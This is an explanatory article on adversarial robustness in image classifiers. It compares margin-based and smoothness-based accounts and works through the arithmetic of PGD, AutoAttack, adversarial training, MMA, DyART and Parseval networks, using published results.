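# Margin and Smoothness as Explanations of Adversarial Robustness, and How a Smoothness Regulariser Can Shrink the Margin

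## What do margin and smoothness mean, and how are networks trained to resist attack?

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone deliberately alters its input. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, which today are neural networks that take in a picture and output a label such as "cat" or "ship". A network can label ordinary photographs almost without error and still mislabel one whose pixel values have been changed too slightly for a person to notice. Szegedy and colleagues identified such inputs in 2013, and the defences that have held up best since then all involve attacking the network while training it.

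The cause of this weakness is less settled. One explanation is that the network has too little margin, meaning that inputs lie too close to the line where its answer changes. Another is that it has too little smoothness, meaning that its output changes too fast as the input changes. *Bridged adversarial training* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023) argues that in one popular training method, the part that rewards smoothness works against the margin. Both terms have more than one meaning in this literature, and the argument depends on which meanings are used.

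### Scores, probabilities and two ways to compare them

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A classifier with three classes produces three raw scores, called logits, and predicts the class with the highest logit. If the logits for a photograph of a cat are 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for ship, the network predicts "cat".

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

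p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

Here the three powers are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665 for cat, 0.245 for dog and 0.090 for ship. Adding the same number to all three logits doesn't change the probabilities. Multiplying the logits by 10, to get 20, 10 and 0, leaves the prediction as "cat" but raises its probability to 0.99995.

Cross-entropy measures how badly the probabilities fit the true label. It is −log p_y, where y is the true class and log is the natural logarithm. For the cat photograph it is −log 0.665 = 0.41. If the true label had been "ship", it would have been −log 0.090 = 2.41. Ordinary training lowers the average cross-entropy over many labelled images by repeatedly nudging the weights in the direction that reduces it fastest.

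The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two sets of probabilities:

KL(p‖q) = Σ_i p_i log(p_i / q_i)

Suppose someone alters the cat photograph and the logits become 1, 1.5 and 0. The probabilities are now 0.332, 0.547 and 0.122, so the prediction changes to "dog". The divergence from the old probabilities to the new is 0.463 − 0.197 − 0.027, or about 0.24. It is zero only when the two sets are identical. Swapping the two sets can change the result, in this case from 0.239 to 0.245. If p is the true label, written as probability 1 on the right class and 0 elsewhere, the formula reduces to the cross-entropy, −log q_y. Kim and colleagues use this to write every loss they study as a KL divergence.

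### Adversarial examples and the budget

An attacker who could change the picture without limit could replace it entirely, so the change must be limited. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm (a rule for the size of a change). The usual choice for images is the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm, ordinary straight-line distance, is also common.

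*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) uses a strict definition. If a classifier labels an input x correctly, an adversarial example is a valid image within distance ε of x that the classifier labels differently. The literature on training uses the term more loosely, for any x* that an attack produces within that distance to raise the loss, including some that leave the prediction unchanged. The unmodified x is the clean example.

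On CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, the attacker's usual budget is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may raise or lower any or all of an image's 3,072 values by up to 8 each.

### Projected gradient descent

The usual way to search for the worst x* within the budget is projected gradient descent (PGD). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it the standard attack. In the ℓ∞ case, PGD works as follows.

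1. Start at the clean image, or at a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image: for each pixel value, how fast the loss would grow if that value rose.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step α, upward where the gradient is positive and downward where it is negative.
4. If any value has now moved further than ε from where it began, pull it back to the limit. This is the "projection".
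5. Repeat from the second step a set number of times. The last image is x*.

In symbols, x_(t+1) = Π(x_t + α · sign ∇_x L(x_t, y)), where Π is the projection and L is the loss. The attack increases the loss, but it is called "descent" because this is the same as descending the negative of the loss. The number after "PGD" is the number of steps, so PGD-20 takes 20 steps. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε.

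### Why robust accuracy depends on the attack

Ideally, one would measure the share of images that the network labels correctly under every permitted change, which Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) call astuteness in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. An attack gives only an upper bound on astuteness. When PGD fails to fool the network on an image, either no adversarial example exists or PGD missed one, and the result is the same either way. Robust accuracy, the share of test images still classified correctly under attack, therefore means little without the name of the attack.

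Mądry and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 network shows the typical size of the effect. It correctly classified 87.3% of clean test images, 56.1% of images attacked with FGSM, 50.0% with PGD-7 and 45.8% with PGD-20.

The gap can be far larger. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained networks against the one-step attack alone. In one run, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5% within one pass through the training data, while the network still resisted the one-step attack. After such a collapse, accuracy under a weak three-step attack can still be 86%. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, describe the same failure and note that accuracy under FGSM can exceed accuracy on clean images.

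Sometimes the trouble lies in the loss that the attack climbs. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the image is

(p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ_(i≠y) p_i ∇z_i

If p_y is very close to 1, every coefficient in this expression is close to 0, and finite-precision arithmetic may round the expression to exactly zero. PGD then has no direction to move in. Croce and Hein point out that large logits alone can cause this, without changing any of the network's decisions. PGD was ineffective on one published CIFAR-10 model because almost all of the gradient entries were zero. When Croce and Hein divided the model's logits by a constant, the same attack worked much better.

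Their remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with nothing for the user to tune. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step size, halving it when progress stalls and restarting from the best point so far. One of these tries to increase the cross-entropy loss. The other tries to increase a loss built from a ratio of logit differences, so rescaling the logits doesn't change it. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the label. The last, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead runs a random search guided by the network's output scores. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

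Croce and Hein ran the battery of attacks on 49 models with deterministic defences from recent papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported in every case but one, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in 8. One CIFAR-10 defence had a reported robust accuracy of 31.4%. Its network still classified 89.48% of images correctly under the cross-entropy attack alone, but none under the attack whose loss is unaffected by rescaling. The robust accuracy of a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained dropped only from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%.

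That record explains why AutoAttack became the common reference. RobustBench, the field's public leaderboard, uses it for every entry and also invites attacks tailored to a particular defence where AutoAttack may overestimate robustness. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimal test, not a definitive one. However, it requires about 100 times as much computation as PGD-20, according to Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022) in *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*, which is why many papers report PGD during development and AutoAttack at the end.

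In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counts 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard at the 8/255 budget. Their average accuracy under AutoAttack is 53.44%. The best of them reaches 75.28%, so it still misclassifies about a quarter of test images under attack, even though CIFAR-10 has only ten categories and the changes to the images are barely visible. Its accuracy on clean images is 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best network without any defence.

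### Adversarial training

Standard adversarial training, or AT, replaces each training image by the worst version of it that the attacker could produce. Its loss for an image x with true class y is

ℓ_AT(x, y) = max over x′ within ε of x of [ −log p_y(x′) ]

and training looks for weights that make the average of this as small as possible. The problem has two layers. On the inside, an attack raises the loss by changing the image. On the outside, training lowers the loss by changing the weights. In practice the two alternate: run PGD on a batch of images against the current network, compute the cross-entropy on the resulting x*, adjust the weights, take the next batch. On CIFAR-10 Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, on the 0–255 scale.

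The worst-case image changes whenever the weights do, so adjusting the weights to reduce the loss at x* might not lower the inner maximum. Danskin's theorem guarantees that it does if the loss is continuously differentiable and x* is a true maximiser, but neither condition holds exactly for these networks. Mădry and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on their observation that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

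According to a survey by Bai, Luo and colleagues (2021), *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*, earlier researchers had already mixed adversarial examples into the training data, but networks trained on one-step attacks remained vulnerable to iterative ones. Training against PGD removed much of this weakness, and Pan still calls adversarial training the most reliable defence known. However, it lowers accuracy on clean images from 95.2% to 87.3% for the architecture that Mądry and colleagues used. It also takes roughly ten times as much computation as ordinary training.

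The AT loss measures only how far the prediction at x* is from the label. It has no term for the clean image or for the difference between the clean and attacked predictions. TRADES, the other widely used method, adds a smoothness term to the ordinary loss on clean images.

### Three margins

The three quantities below are all called "margin". All three are zero at the decision boundary, where two classes tie for first place, but they have little else in common.

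The input-space margin is the distance from an input to the nearest point where the predicted class changes. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, define it for a correctly classified input as the size of the shortest successful perturbation:

d(x, y) = min ‖δ‖ such that the classifier mislabels x + δ

Of the three, d(x, y) is the most closely tied to robustness. If the classifier labels x correctly, an attack within the budget ε can succeed when d(x, y) is smaller than ε, but not when it is larger. No formula gives d for a general network, so Ding and colleagues estimate it by running PGD and then searching along the line between the clean and attacked images for the point where the label flips. This estimate can be too high but not too low, because a shorter perturbation may exist in a direction that PGD did not try.

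The logit margin is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit, z_y − max_(i≠y) z_i, so a negative margin means the prediction is wrong. The margin is 2 − 1 = 1 for the clean cat photograph and 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 for the altered one.

The probability margin does the same with probabilities:

M(x) = p_y − max_(i≠y) p_i

The probability margin is 0.665 − 0.245 = 0.42 for the clean cat and 0.332 − 0.547 = −0.215 for the altered one. Kim and colleagues measure this margin. It always lies between −1 and 1, and it depends on all the logits because each of them enters the softmax total. For example, raising the clean cat's ship logit from 0 to 1 leaves the logit margin at 1 but lowers the probability margin from 0.42 to 0.36. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) use this dependence to build a stronger attack in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*.

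Both output margins come from a single pass through the network, so recording them for thousands of images takes little compute, but neither is a distance between images.

### Two measures of smoothness

A smooth model is one whose output changes little when its input changes slightly. The local Lipschitz constant makes this precise as a slope. In Yang and colleagues' definition, a function f is L-locally Lipschitz at radius r around x if, for every x′ within distance r and every class i,

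|f(x)_i − f(x′)_i| ≤ L · dist(x, x′)

The smallest L that works is the largest ratio of output change to input change anywhere in that neighbourhood. Lower means smoother.

Kim and colleagues instead use KL(p‖p*), where p is the prediction on the clean example and p* is the prediction on the adversarial example x*. A lower value again means smoother. This measure is easier to compute, but it uses only one adversarial point, so its value depends on the attack that produced x*. It is also computed from probabilities, which flatten out near 0 and 1.

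The flattening can make the two measures move in opposite directions. If an attack on the cat photograph only changes the logits from (2, 1, 0) to (1.5, 1, 0), the prediction stays the same and the KL divergence is 0.029. Multiplying the network's logits by 10 everywhere makes their Lipschitz constant ten times larger, but the KL divergence falls to about 0.006, because the probability of "cat" is now above 0.99 both before and after the attack. If the attack does flip the label, as in the earlier example with logits of (1, 1.5, 0), the same rescaling raises the divergence from 0.24 to about 5.

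### A classifier simple enough to solve

All of these quantities have exact formulas for a linear classifier. Let f(x) = w·x + b, where w is a list of weights, one for each input value, and b is a constant. The classifier predicts one class when f(x) is positive and the other when it is negative, so the decision boundary is where f(x) = 0.

A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. To reach the boundary it must change the score by |f(x)|. How far can a perturbation of a given size move the score? The dual norm of w, written ‖w‖*, answers exactly that: it is the largest value w·δ can take when δ has size 1. A perturbation of size s can therefore move the score by at most s‖w‖*, and a well-chosen one achieves this. Setting s‖w‖* equal to |f(x)| gives the distance to the boundary:

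distance = |f(x)| / ‖w‖*

The dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of the weights when the budget is measured in the ℓ∞ norm, and the ordinary length of w when it is measured in the ℓ2 norm.

A linear classifier with w = (3, −4) and b = 1 gives the point x = (2, 1), whose true class is positive, a score of 6 − 4 + 1 = 3. The dual norm of w for ℓ∞ is 3 + 4 = 7, so the ℓ∞ distance from x to the decision boundary is 3/7, about 0.43. Lowering the first input value by 3/7 and raising the second by 3/7 reduces the score by 9/7 + 12/7 = 3, which puts the point on the boundary. The ℓ2 distance is 3/5 = 0.6, so a distance should be stated with its norm.

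Multiplying w and b by 10 multiplies every score by 10 without changing its sign, so the boundary stays where it was. To compute the output margins, we give the positive class logit f(x) and the negative class logit 0.

| Quantity at x = (2, 1) | w = (3, −4), b = 1 | w = (30, −40), b = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 3 | 30 |
| Slope (Lipschitz constant of f, ℓ∞) | 7 | 70 |
| Probability margin | 0.905 | just under 1 |
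| Input-space margin (ℓ∞) | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The two classifiers are equally robust to attack, because robustness depends on the logit margin divided by the slope, and the factor of 10 cancels in that ratio. The second classifier would seem ten times safer if we compared only the logit margins, and ten times less safe if we compared only the slopes.

The same can be done with a deep network. Multiplying the weights and constants of the last layer by 10 multiplies every logit by 10 but changes no predictions, on clean or attacked images. So we can't draw a definite conclusion about robustness from a report that a training method gives "a larger margin" or "a smaller margin" unless we know which margin is meant.

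Kim and colleagues argue that the smoothness term in TRADES reduces the probability margin. Does that term also bring the decision boundary closer to the images, or does it only make the network's predictions less confident? And if smoothness and margin do conflict, does removing the conflict make networks harder to fool?

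## Are networks vulnerable because their inputs lie too close to the decision boundary?

In one sense they must be, because an attack can flip a correct prediction only when the input's margin, its distance to the decision boundary, is smaller than the attack budget. True robust accuracy is therefore the share of images that the network classifies correctly with a margin larger than the budget. Images classified correctly with a smaller margin make up what later work calls the boundary error. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, Wu and Yu (2019) prove that the distance to the boundary equals the smallest change that flips a prediction, which was Szegedy and colleagues' original measure of robustness.

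This makes the margin account hard to refute, but it also means that saying the distance is too short only restates the problem until something explains why it is short. Several explanations attribute the short distance to what ordinary training rewards. The account can also be tested in practice. AT uses one fixed budget and never measures a distance, so if short distances are the problem, methods that measure and lengthen them should do better.

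### The closest input and the typical input

Wu and Yu distinguish the minimum margin, which is the distance from the decision boundary to the closest input, from the average margin, which is the mean distance over all inputs. They argue that ordinary training raises the minimum and lowers the average, and that the average matters more for robustness.

The first half of the argument rests on a theorem by Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. The theorem covers a linear classifier f(x) = w·x, trained by gradient descent on the cross-entropy, with training data that it can separate perfectly. Once every point is on the right side of the boundary, larger weights always reduce the loss further, so the length of w grows without limit. Its direction, however, converges to the one that puts the boundary as far as possible, in ℓ2 distance,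 from the closest training point. A support vector machine (SVM), an older kind of classifier, is designed to find this same solution. Researchers call it an implicit bias of gradient descent because the loss contains no term for this distance.

The loss has an exponential tail, so a correctly classified point with score s has an influence on the weights of roughly e^(−s). A point with score 5 therefore has about 150 times the influence of a point with score 10. When the weights have doubled, the scores are 10 and 20, and the ratio is about 22,000. Late in training, only the closest points have much influence, and the boundary turns to increase its distance from them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as a phase in which the norm of the weights grows while their direction slowly rotates.

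The other points can end up much closer to the decision boundary. Suppose nine positive inputs lie at (4, 0) and a tenth at (0, 1), with ten negative inputs at the mirror-image positions.

| Boundary chosen to maximise | Margin at (4, 0) | Margin at (0, 1) | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| the average margin | 4.00 | 0.03 | 3.60 |
| the minimum margin | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Gradient descent moves toward the boundary in the second row. Whether this makes the network less robust depends on the attacker's budget. With a budget of 0.5, the second boundary resists every attack, while the first fails on one input in ten. With a budget of 1, the first still fails on only one input in ten, but the second fails on all of them. The average margin is therefore also an imperfect guide, because robust accuracy depends on how many margins exceed the budget, and a few very large margins can raise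 the average without protecting the other inputs.

Wu and Yu trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 0s from 1s in MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. The two digits are linearly separable, so the theorem applies, and each image's distance to the boundary is exactly |w·x|/‖w‖. The minimum margin rose throughout training towards the SVM's value, as predicted. But the average margin fell sharply in the first few passes through the data and kept falling after the training error reached zero. The boundary moved closer to most images, and the smallest successful perturbations became harder to see. The same happened on test images while the test error did not rise, so ordinary overfitting can't be the cause.

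Wu and Yu repeated the measurement on three kinds of model, from linear to convolutional, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The pattern reappeared in every case except the convolutional network on MNIST, whose average margin stayed between 0.94 and 1.08. Computing the exact distance to the decision boundary is NP-hard for deep networks and infeasible at any realistic size, so they estimated it by dividing the logit gap by a local Lipschitz constant. They took this constant from the largest gradient among about 50,000 random points near each image.

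Such estimates can be far off. Wu and Yu also trained networks with an added reward for a large average margin. For the convolutional network on MNIST, they report an average margin of 1.40 and that 97.33% of test images survived an ℓ2 attack of size 2.0. If those images really had no adversarial examples within that distance, the average margin would have to be at least 1.95. Either the estimate is much too low or the attack missed many adversarial examples.

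The theorem may not carry over to the networks that people attack. It concerns ℓ2 distance, whereas the usual budget is ℓ∞. Soudry and colleagues stress that it is specific to gradient descent, and that adaptive optimisers such as Adam have a different bias. Related theorems cover some deep networks, but they describe a margin relative to the size of the weights, as Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) explain in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*. In some constructed cases, training then ends at a solution that is provably less robust than another available one. Wu and Yu say that the minimum and average margins need not conflict, and don't in highly symmetric data. They observed their trade-off in a handful of small models, and proved only one half of it in the linear case.

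### A loss that can vanish while the boundary stays put

A second explanation doesn't require any conflict between inputs. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 10 leaves the boundary unchanged but cuts the cat photograph's cross-entropy from 0.41 to about 0.00005. Liu and Chan (2022), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness From The Perspective of Effective Margin Regularization*, argue that training reduces the loss in this way. Once the network classifies an image correctly, growth in the logits can drive the loss towards zero, and the gradient that might have moved the boundary shrinks too.

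They track what they call the effective margin:

min over j ≠ y of (z_y − z_j) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_j‖₂

where the gradients are with respect to the image. This is the linear classifier's distance formula applied to a deep network. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, so they are linear in a small region around each image. The formula gives the true distance if the nearest boundary lies within that region, and is an approximation otherwise. Rescaling the logits doesn't affect it.

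If growing weights are the problem, restraining them should help. Liu and Chan varied weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, in a fully connected network trained on clean MNIST images. With a decay of 0.0001, the average effective margin on test images was 0.79, and 4.69% of images survived PGD-20 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. With a decay of 0.01, the margin was 1.31 and 48.41% survived. Penalising the gradients of the logits directly raised the margin to 2.24 and the survival rate to 87.56%, close to the 92.62% that AT achieved. The same penalty helped a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 much less, with 16.37% of images surviving PGD-10, compared with about 32% after AT.

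Adding the penalty to adversarial training also raised a large CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under AutoAttack, from 50.31% to 52.20%. Adding it to TRADES raised that accuracy from 52.19% to 52.73%.

A larger effective margin doesn't always mean a more robust network. In one pair of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, the one with stronger weight decay had the larger average margin (1.22 against 1.09) but the lower accuracy under attack (22.98% against 32.47%). That network also labelled only 34.73% of clean images correctly. Liu and Chan plot effective margins for correctly classified images only, and an average over those images can rise because the network gets only the easy ones right.

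This argument is in some tension with the theorem of Soudry and colleagues, in which the boundary improves as the weights grow, but the two are compatible because the boundary improves much more slowly than the loss falls. After t steps, the loss has fallen roughly as 1/t, while the gap between the current minimum margin and the best possible one has shrunk only as 1/log t. Halving that gap requires squaring the number of steps, so the gap left after a thousand steps takes about a million steps to halve, by which time the loss is negligible.

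Smorodinsky and colleagues have now proved the same rate for a non-linear network. They chose the smallest case they could: two ReLU neurons and two training inputs, at −1 and 1. The best boundary is at 0, which gives a margin of 1. Once each neuron responds to only one of the inputs, the boundary lies at

x* = (b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂)

where w and b are the neurons' weights and constants. The numerator settles at a value fixed by the random starting weights. The denominator grows only like the logarithm of the number of steps, so x* creeps towards 0 at a rate of 1/ln t for almost every starting point.

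In about a tenth of successful runs the numerator settles at 1 or more. Getting within 0.01 of the best margin then needs a denominator of about 100, which takes more than 10^40 steps at a logarithmic rate. Getting within 0.1 needs a denominator of only about 10, which gradient descent can reach. Smorodinsky and colleagues conclude that larger networks are unlikely to converge faster, though they prove nothing about them. Slow convergence explains why margins stay below their optimum, but an image classifier that fails at 8/255 might be failing mainly for another reason.

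### Max-margin adversarial training

If training neglects the distances from inputs to the decision boundary, one remedy is to include them in the loss. Training then needs the direction in weight space that increases each distance, which is difficult to compute because the distance is itself the solution to a search problem that changes whenever the weights do.

Ding and colleagues found that, to increase an input's margin, it is enough to lower the loss at the point reached by its shortest successful perturbation. For example, under the linear classifier with w = (3, −4) and b = 1, the input (2, 1) has a score of 3 and an ℓ∞ margin of 3/7, about 0.43. Its shortest successful perturbation leads to the boundary point (1.57, 1.43), where the score is 0. If training raises b to 1.7, the score at that point rises to 0.7, so the point is now classified correctly. The score at the input rises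 to 3.7 and its margin to 3.7/7, about 0.53. The margin grows by 0.1, which is the gain in score at the old boundary point, 0.7, divided by the slope of 7.

The same reasoning holds for a curved boundary if the shortest perturbation is unique and the update is small. No error lay closer than the old boundary point, and after the update that point is no longer an error, so the nearest error must be further away. Max-margin adversarial training (MMA) applies this reasoning to each batch of images.

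1. Separate the images that the network labels correctly from those that it gets wrong.
2. For the wrong ones, use the ordinary cross-entropy on the clean image.
3. For the correct ones, approximate the shortest successful perturbation δ* with PGD and a search along the line it finds.
4. If δ* is shorter than a chosen cap, add the cross-entropy at x + δ*. Images with larger margins need no further push.
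5. Add some clean cross-entropy for the correct images as well, and adjust the weights to lower the total.

The last step includes the clean loss because, without it, the loss became so flat around each image that PGD had trouble finding short perturbations.

This analysis also shows a weakness in AT. Suppose AT uses a loss based on the logit margin. When the budget equals an image's margin, AT maximises that margin exactly. With a smaller budget it maximises a lower bound on the margin, which still helps. With a larger budget it maximises only an upper bound. The attacked image is then beyond the boundary, and training can make the mistake on it less severe while the boundary moves closer to the clean image.

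Ding and colleagues saw signs of this on CIFAR-10 with ℓ2 perturbations, where they tracked the margins of 500 training images during training. At the end, 37.8% of the margins were below 0.05 in the AT network, compared with 20.4% in the MMA network. AT had also pushed some margins beyond its perturbation budget of 2.5, and later work has argued that such excessive margins are themselves harmful.

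The gains in ℓ∞ accuracy were smaller. Under a combination of repeated PGD attacks and attacks transferred from other networks, MMA reached 47.18% at 8/255 and 18.91% at 16/255, compared with 46.47% and 12.33% for AT trained at 8/255. TRADES scored higher than both at 8/255, with 52.92%. MMA was much less sensitive to its settings than AT. AT with a budget of 24/255 ended near 10%, which is chance level, whereas MMA with a cap of 32/255 trained normally.

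### Moving the boundary directly

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, asked what one AT update does to each margin. They define the speed of the boundary relative to an image as the rate at which that image's margin grows, and derive a formula for it:

speed = (rate of change of the logit margin at the nearest boundary point) / (dual norm of the logit margin's gradient there)

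The linear example above is the simplest case, with a change of 0.7 divided by a slope of 7.

In one experiment, two partly trained CIFAR-10 networks, one from ordinary training and one from adversarial training (AT), each received a single AT update on one batch. Among the correctly classified images in that batch with margins below 8/255, the decision boundary moved closer to 28.8% in one network and 29.4% in the other, even though the update was meant to protect them. A network uses the same weights for every image, so an update that increases one image's margin can reduce another's.

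Dynamics-aware robust training (DyART) is designed to reduce this conflict. It trains on the ordinary loss plus a term that decreases as an image's margin grows. It uses the speed formula to follow the true gradient of the margin, whereas MMA treats the slope in the formula as a constant. To save computation, DyART replaces the highest rival logit with a smooth approximation, which gives a "soft" boundary slightly closer to the image than the real one. Increasing the distance to the soft boundary therefore raises a lower bound on the true margin.

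After one DyART update, 15.3% of the most vulnerable images in the ordinarily trained network lost margin, down from 29.2%. DyART's loss is meant to give the smallest margins the most weight, but with the published settings the difference in weight is small if distances are measured on the 0-to-1 pixel scale. An image on the boundary then gets about 1.2 times the weight of one 16/255 away, and the loss is zero for images farther away than that.

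Xu and colleagues also compared fully trained networks under AutoAttack. Two of their baselines, GAIRAT and MAIL, give more weight in training to images that seem close to the boundary. GAIRAT judges this by the number of attack steps needed to flip the label, and MAIL by an output margin. These are the results on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

| Method | How it takes distance into account | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 |
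|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | it doesn't | 85.65 | 53.20 | 16.12 |
| TRADES | it doesn't | 82.92 | 54.28 | 21.59 |
| MMA | loss at the nearest boundary point | 83.22 | 44.02 | 13.78 |
| GAIRAT | attack steps needed | 86.59 | 38.16 | 7.55 |
| MAIL with TRADES | output margin | 83.96 | 50.14 | 16.98 |
| DyART | distance to the soft boundary | 85.55 | 54.69 | 20.79 |

In this comparison, MMA loses its small advantage over AT and does worse at every budget tested, including the large ones where it was supposed to help most. Liu and Chan left MMA out of their own experiments because it had performed poorly under AutoAttack. At 8/255, both methods that weight images by a proxy for distance also do worse than plain AT and TRADES.

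DyART, which comes closest to acting directly on the distance to the decision boundary, has the best result at 8/255. It leads TRADES by only 0.4 percentage points there and falls behind it at 16/255, though its clean accuracy is 2.6 points higher. More data made a much bigger difference than the new objective. With extra generated images, the same architecture trained with DyART reached 63.89%.

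*Does simple trump complex?* (Brooks, Davel and Mouton, 2025) investigates which parts of DyART make it effective by adding its components to an older, simpler margin loss. That loss estimates the distance to the decision boundary as the logit gap divided by the slope at the clean image, and treats the slope as a constant when updating the weights. The experiments use VGG-16, a mid-sized network, on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The middle column below gives accuracy under the cross-entropy attack alone, which is one of the four attacks in AutoAttack.

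| Training loss | Clean | Cross-entropy attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple margin loss | 87.35 | 14.29 | 0 |
| with a period of ordinary training first | 86.44 | 27.64 | 0 |
| with that period and DyART's exponential cost | 83.60 | 49.26 | 0.13 |
| with a more accurate distance search | 85.24 | 5.40 | 0 |
| with that search and the soft boundary | 85.26 | 25.70 | 0 |
| Full DyART | 72.81 | 33.52 | 33.24 |

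The third row shows why testing with one attack can mislead. The network had an apparent robust accuracy of 49.26%, but its true robust accuracy was almost zero. Croce and Hein found the same pattern in a defence whose large logits had left the cross-entropy attack with too little gradient. That may have happened here too, since a loss that treats the slope as constant trains the network only to widen the logit gap. Brooks and colleagues didn't measure the logits, so this is a guess.

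The DyART paper attributes the method's success to its accurate margin gradient. Measuring the distance more accurately, which takes far more computation, didn't help by itself. The results suggest that the gradient matters, but they don't isolate its effect, because full DyART also includes all the other components and no variant removes only the accurate gradient.

### What a short distance leaves unexplained

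Every method above replaces the true distance with a quantity that is easier to compute, so the poor results of several of them don't refute the margin account. A critic could equally say that the account has never been properly tested. The best available test compares DyART with TRADES, and their results are nearly even, although TRADES doesn't measure distance.

In *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020) propose measuring a different distance, which they call boundary thickness. They take a line from an image to an adversarial example and track the probability of the image's class minus that of the adversarial example's class. Boundary thickness is the average length of the stretch where this difference lies between two chosen values, such as 0 and 0.75. The boundary is thin where the network switches abruptly from confidence in one class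 to confidence in the other. With suitable choices of the line and the two values, thickness reduces to the ordinary margin.

In experiments by Yang, Khanna and colleagues, five common ways of regularising adversarial training, including weight decay and early stopping, thickened the boundary and narrowed the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images. They report that networks with different gaps could be distinguished by boundary thickness but not by margin. However, they define a network's margin as the minimum over the data set, which Wu and Yu consider the less informative summary.

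Thickness has its own problem because it depends on the scale of the logits. For the linear classifier with w = (3, −4), the stretch between 0 and 0.75 has an ℓ2 length of 0.39. Multiplying the weights and the constant by 10 shortens it to 0.039 without changing any prediction, so two equally robust classifiers can differ tenfold in thickness. A correlation between thickness and robustness may therefore partly reflect how confident the networks are.

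Yang, Khanna and colleagues also discuss an earlier idea, boundary tilting, which does offer an explanation for why inputs lie close to the boundary. Natural images occupy only a thin sheet in the space of possible pixel values. A boundary can separate the classes well along this sheet but be tilted so far that it lies close to most of the sheet. A small step off the sheet, in a direction in which natural images never vary, then crosses the boundary. They prove that, for linear classifiers on separable data, a thicker boundary limits the worst-case tilt away from the SVM solution.

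For a linear classifier, an input's distance to the decision boundary is its logit margin divided by the slope, and for a deep network this holds approximately near each image. A short distance can therefore come from scores that are too close together or from a slope that is too steep, and the margin account leaves open which of these is the cause. The remedies in this literature often act on the slope. Liu and Chan enlarge the effective margin by penalising the gradients of the logits. Wu and Yu combine a reward for a large average margin with a constraint on the network's Lipschitz constant. The constraint alone accounts for most of the benefit in their fully connected CIFAR-10 network, where it raised the estimated average margin from 0.17 to 0.45, and the reward added only another 0.09.

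## Are networks vulnerable because their outputs change too fast?

Early papers on adversarial examples, including Szegedy and colleagues', attributed them to network scores that change sharply over tiny distances. At first sight, measurements fit this explanation well. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang and colleagues estimated local Lipschitz constants for a range of CIFAR-10 networks. The average constant was 426 for an ordinarily trained network, which misclassified every test image under PGD-10. It was 8 for the smoothest network they trained, which classified 52.3% of test images correctly under the same attack.

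Smoothness is also easier to build into a network than distance to the decision boundary, and researchers have long been trying to do so.

### Early attempts to make networks smoother

In 1992 Drucker and LeCun introduced double backpropagation, which restrained a network's slope to improve its accuracy on new data. Modern input-gradient penalties apply the same idea to robustness. They add the squared length of the loss's gradient to the loss itself:

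L(x, y) + β‖∇_x L(x, y)‖²

where the gradient is with respect to the image. The penalty measures the slope only at the training image, so the loss can be flat there and steep a short distance away.

Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, tried to limit the slope everywhere. In a simple chain of layers, the network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the layers' constants, so ten layers that can each double a change could together multiply it by 1,024. Parseval networks keep each hidden layer's constant near 1. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, its constant in ℓ2 distance is W's largest singular value, which is the most that W can stretch any input. After each ordinary training step, Parseval training makes a second update:

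W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW

This turns a singular value s into (1 + β)s − βs³, which is closer to 1. With β = 0.1, for example, 1.2 becomes 1.15 and 0.8 becomes 0.83.

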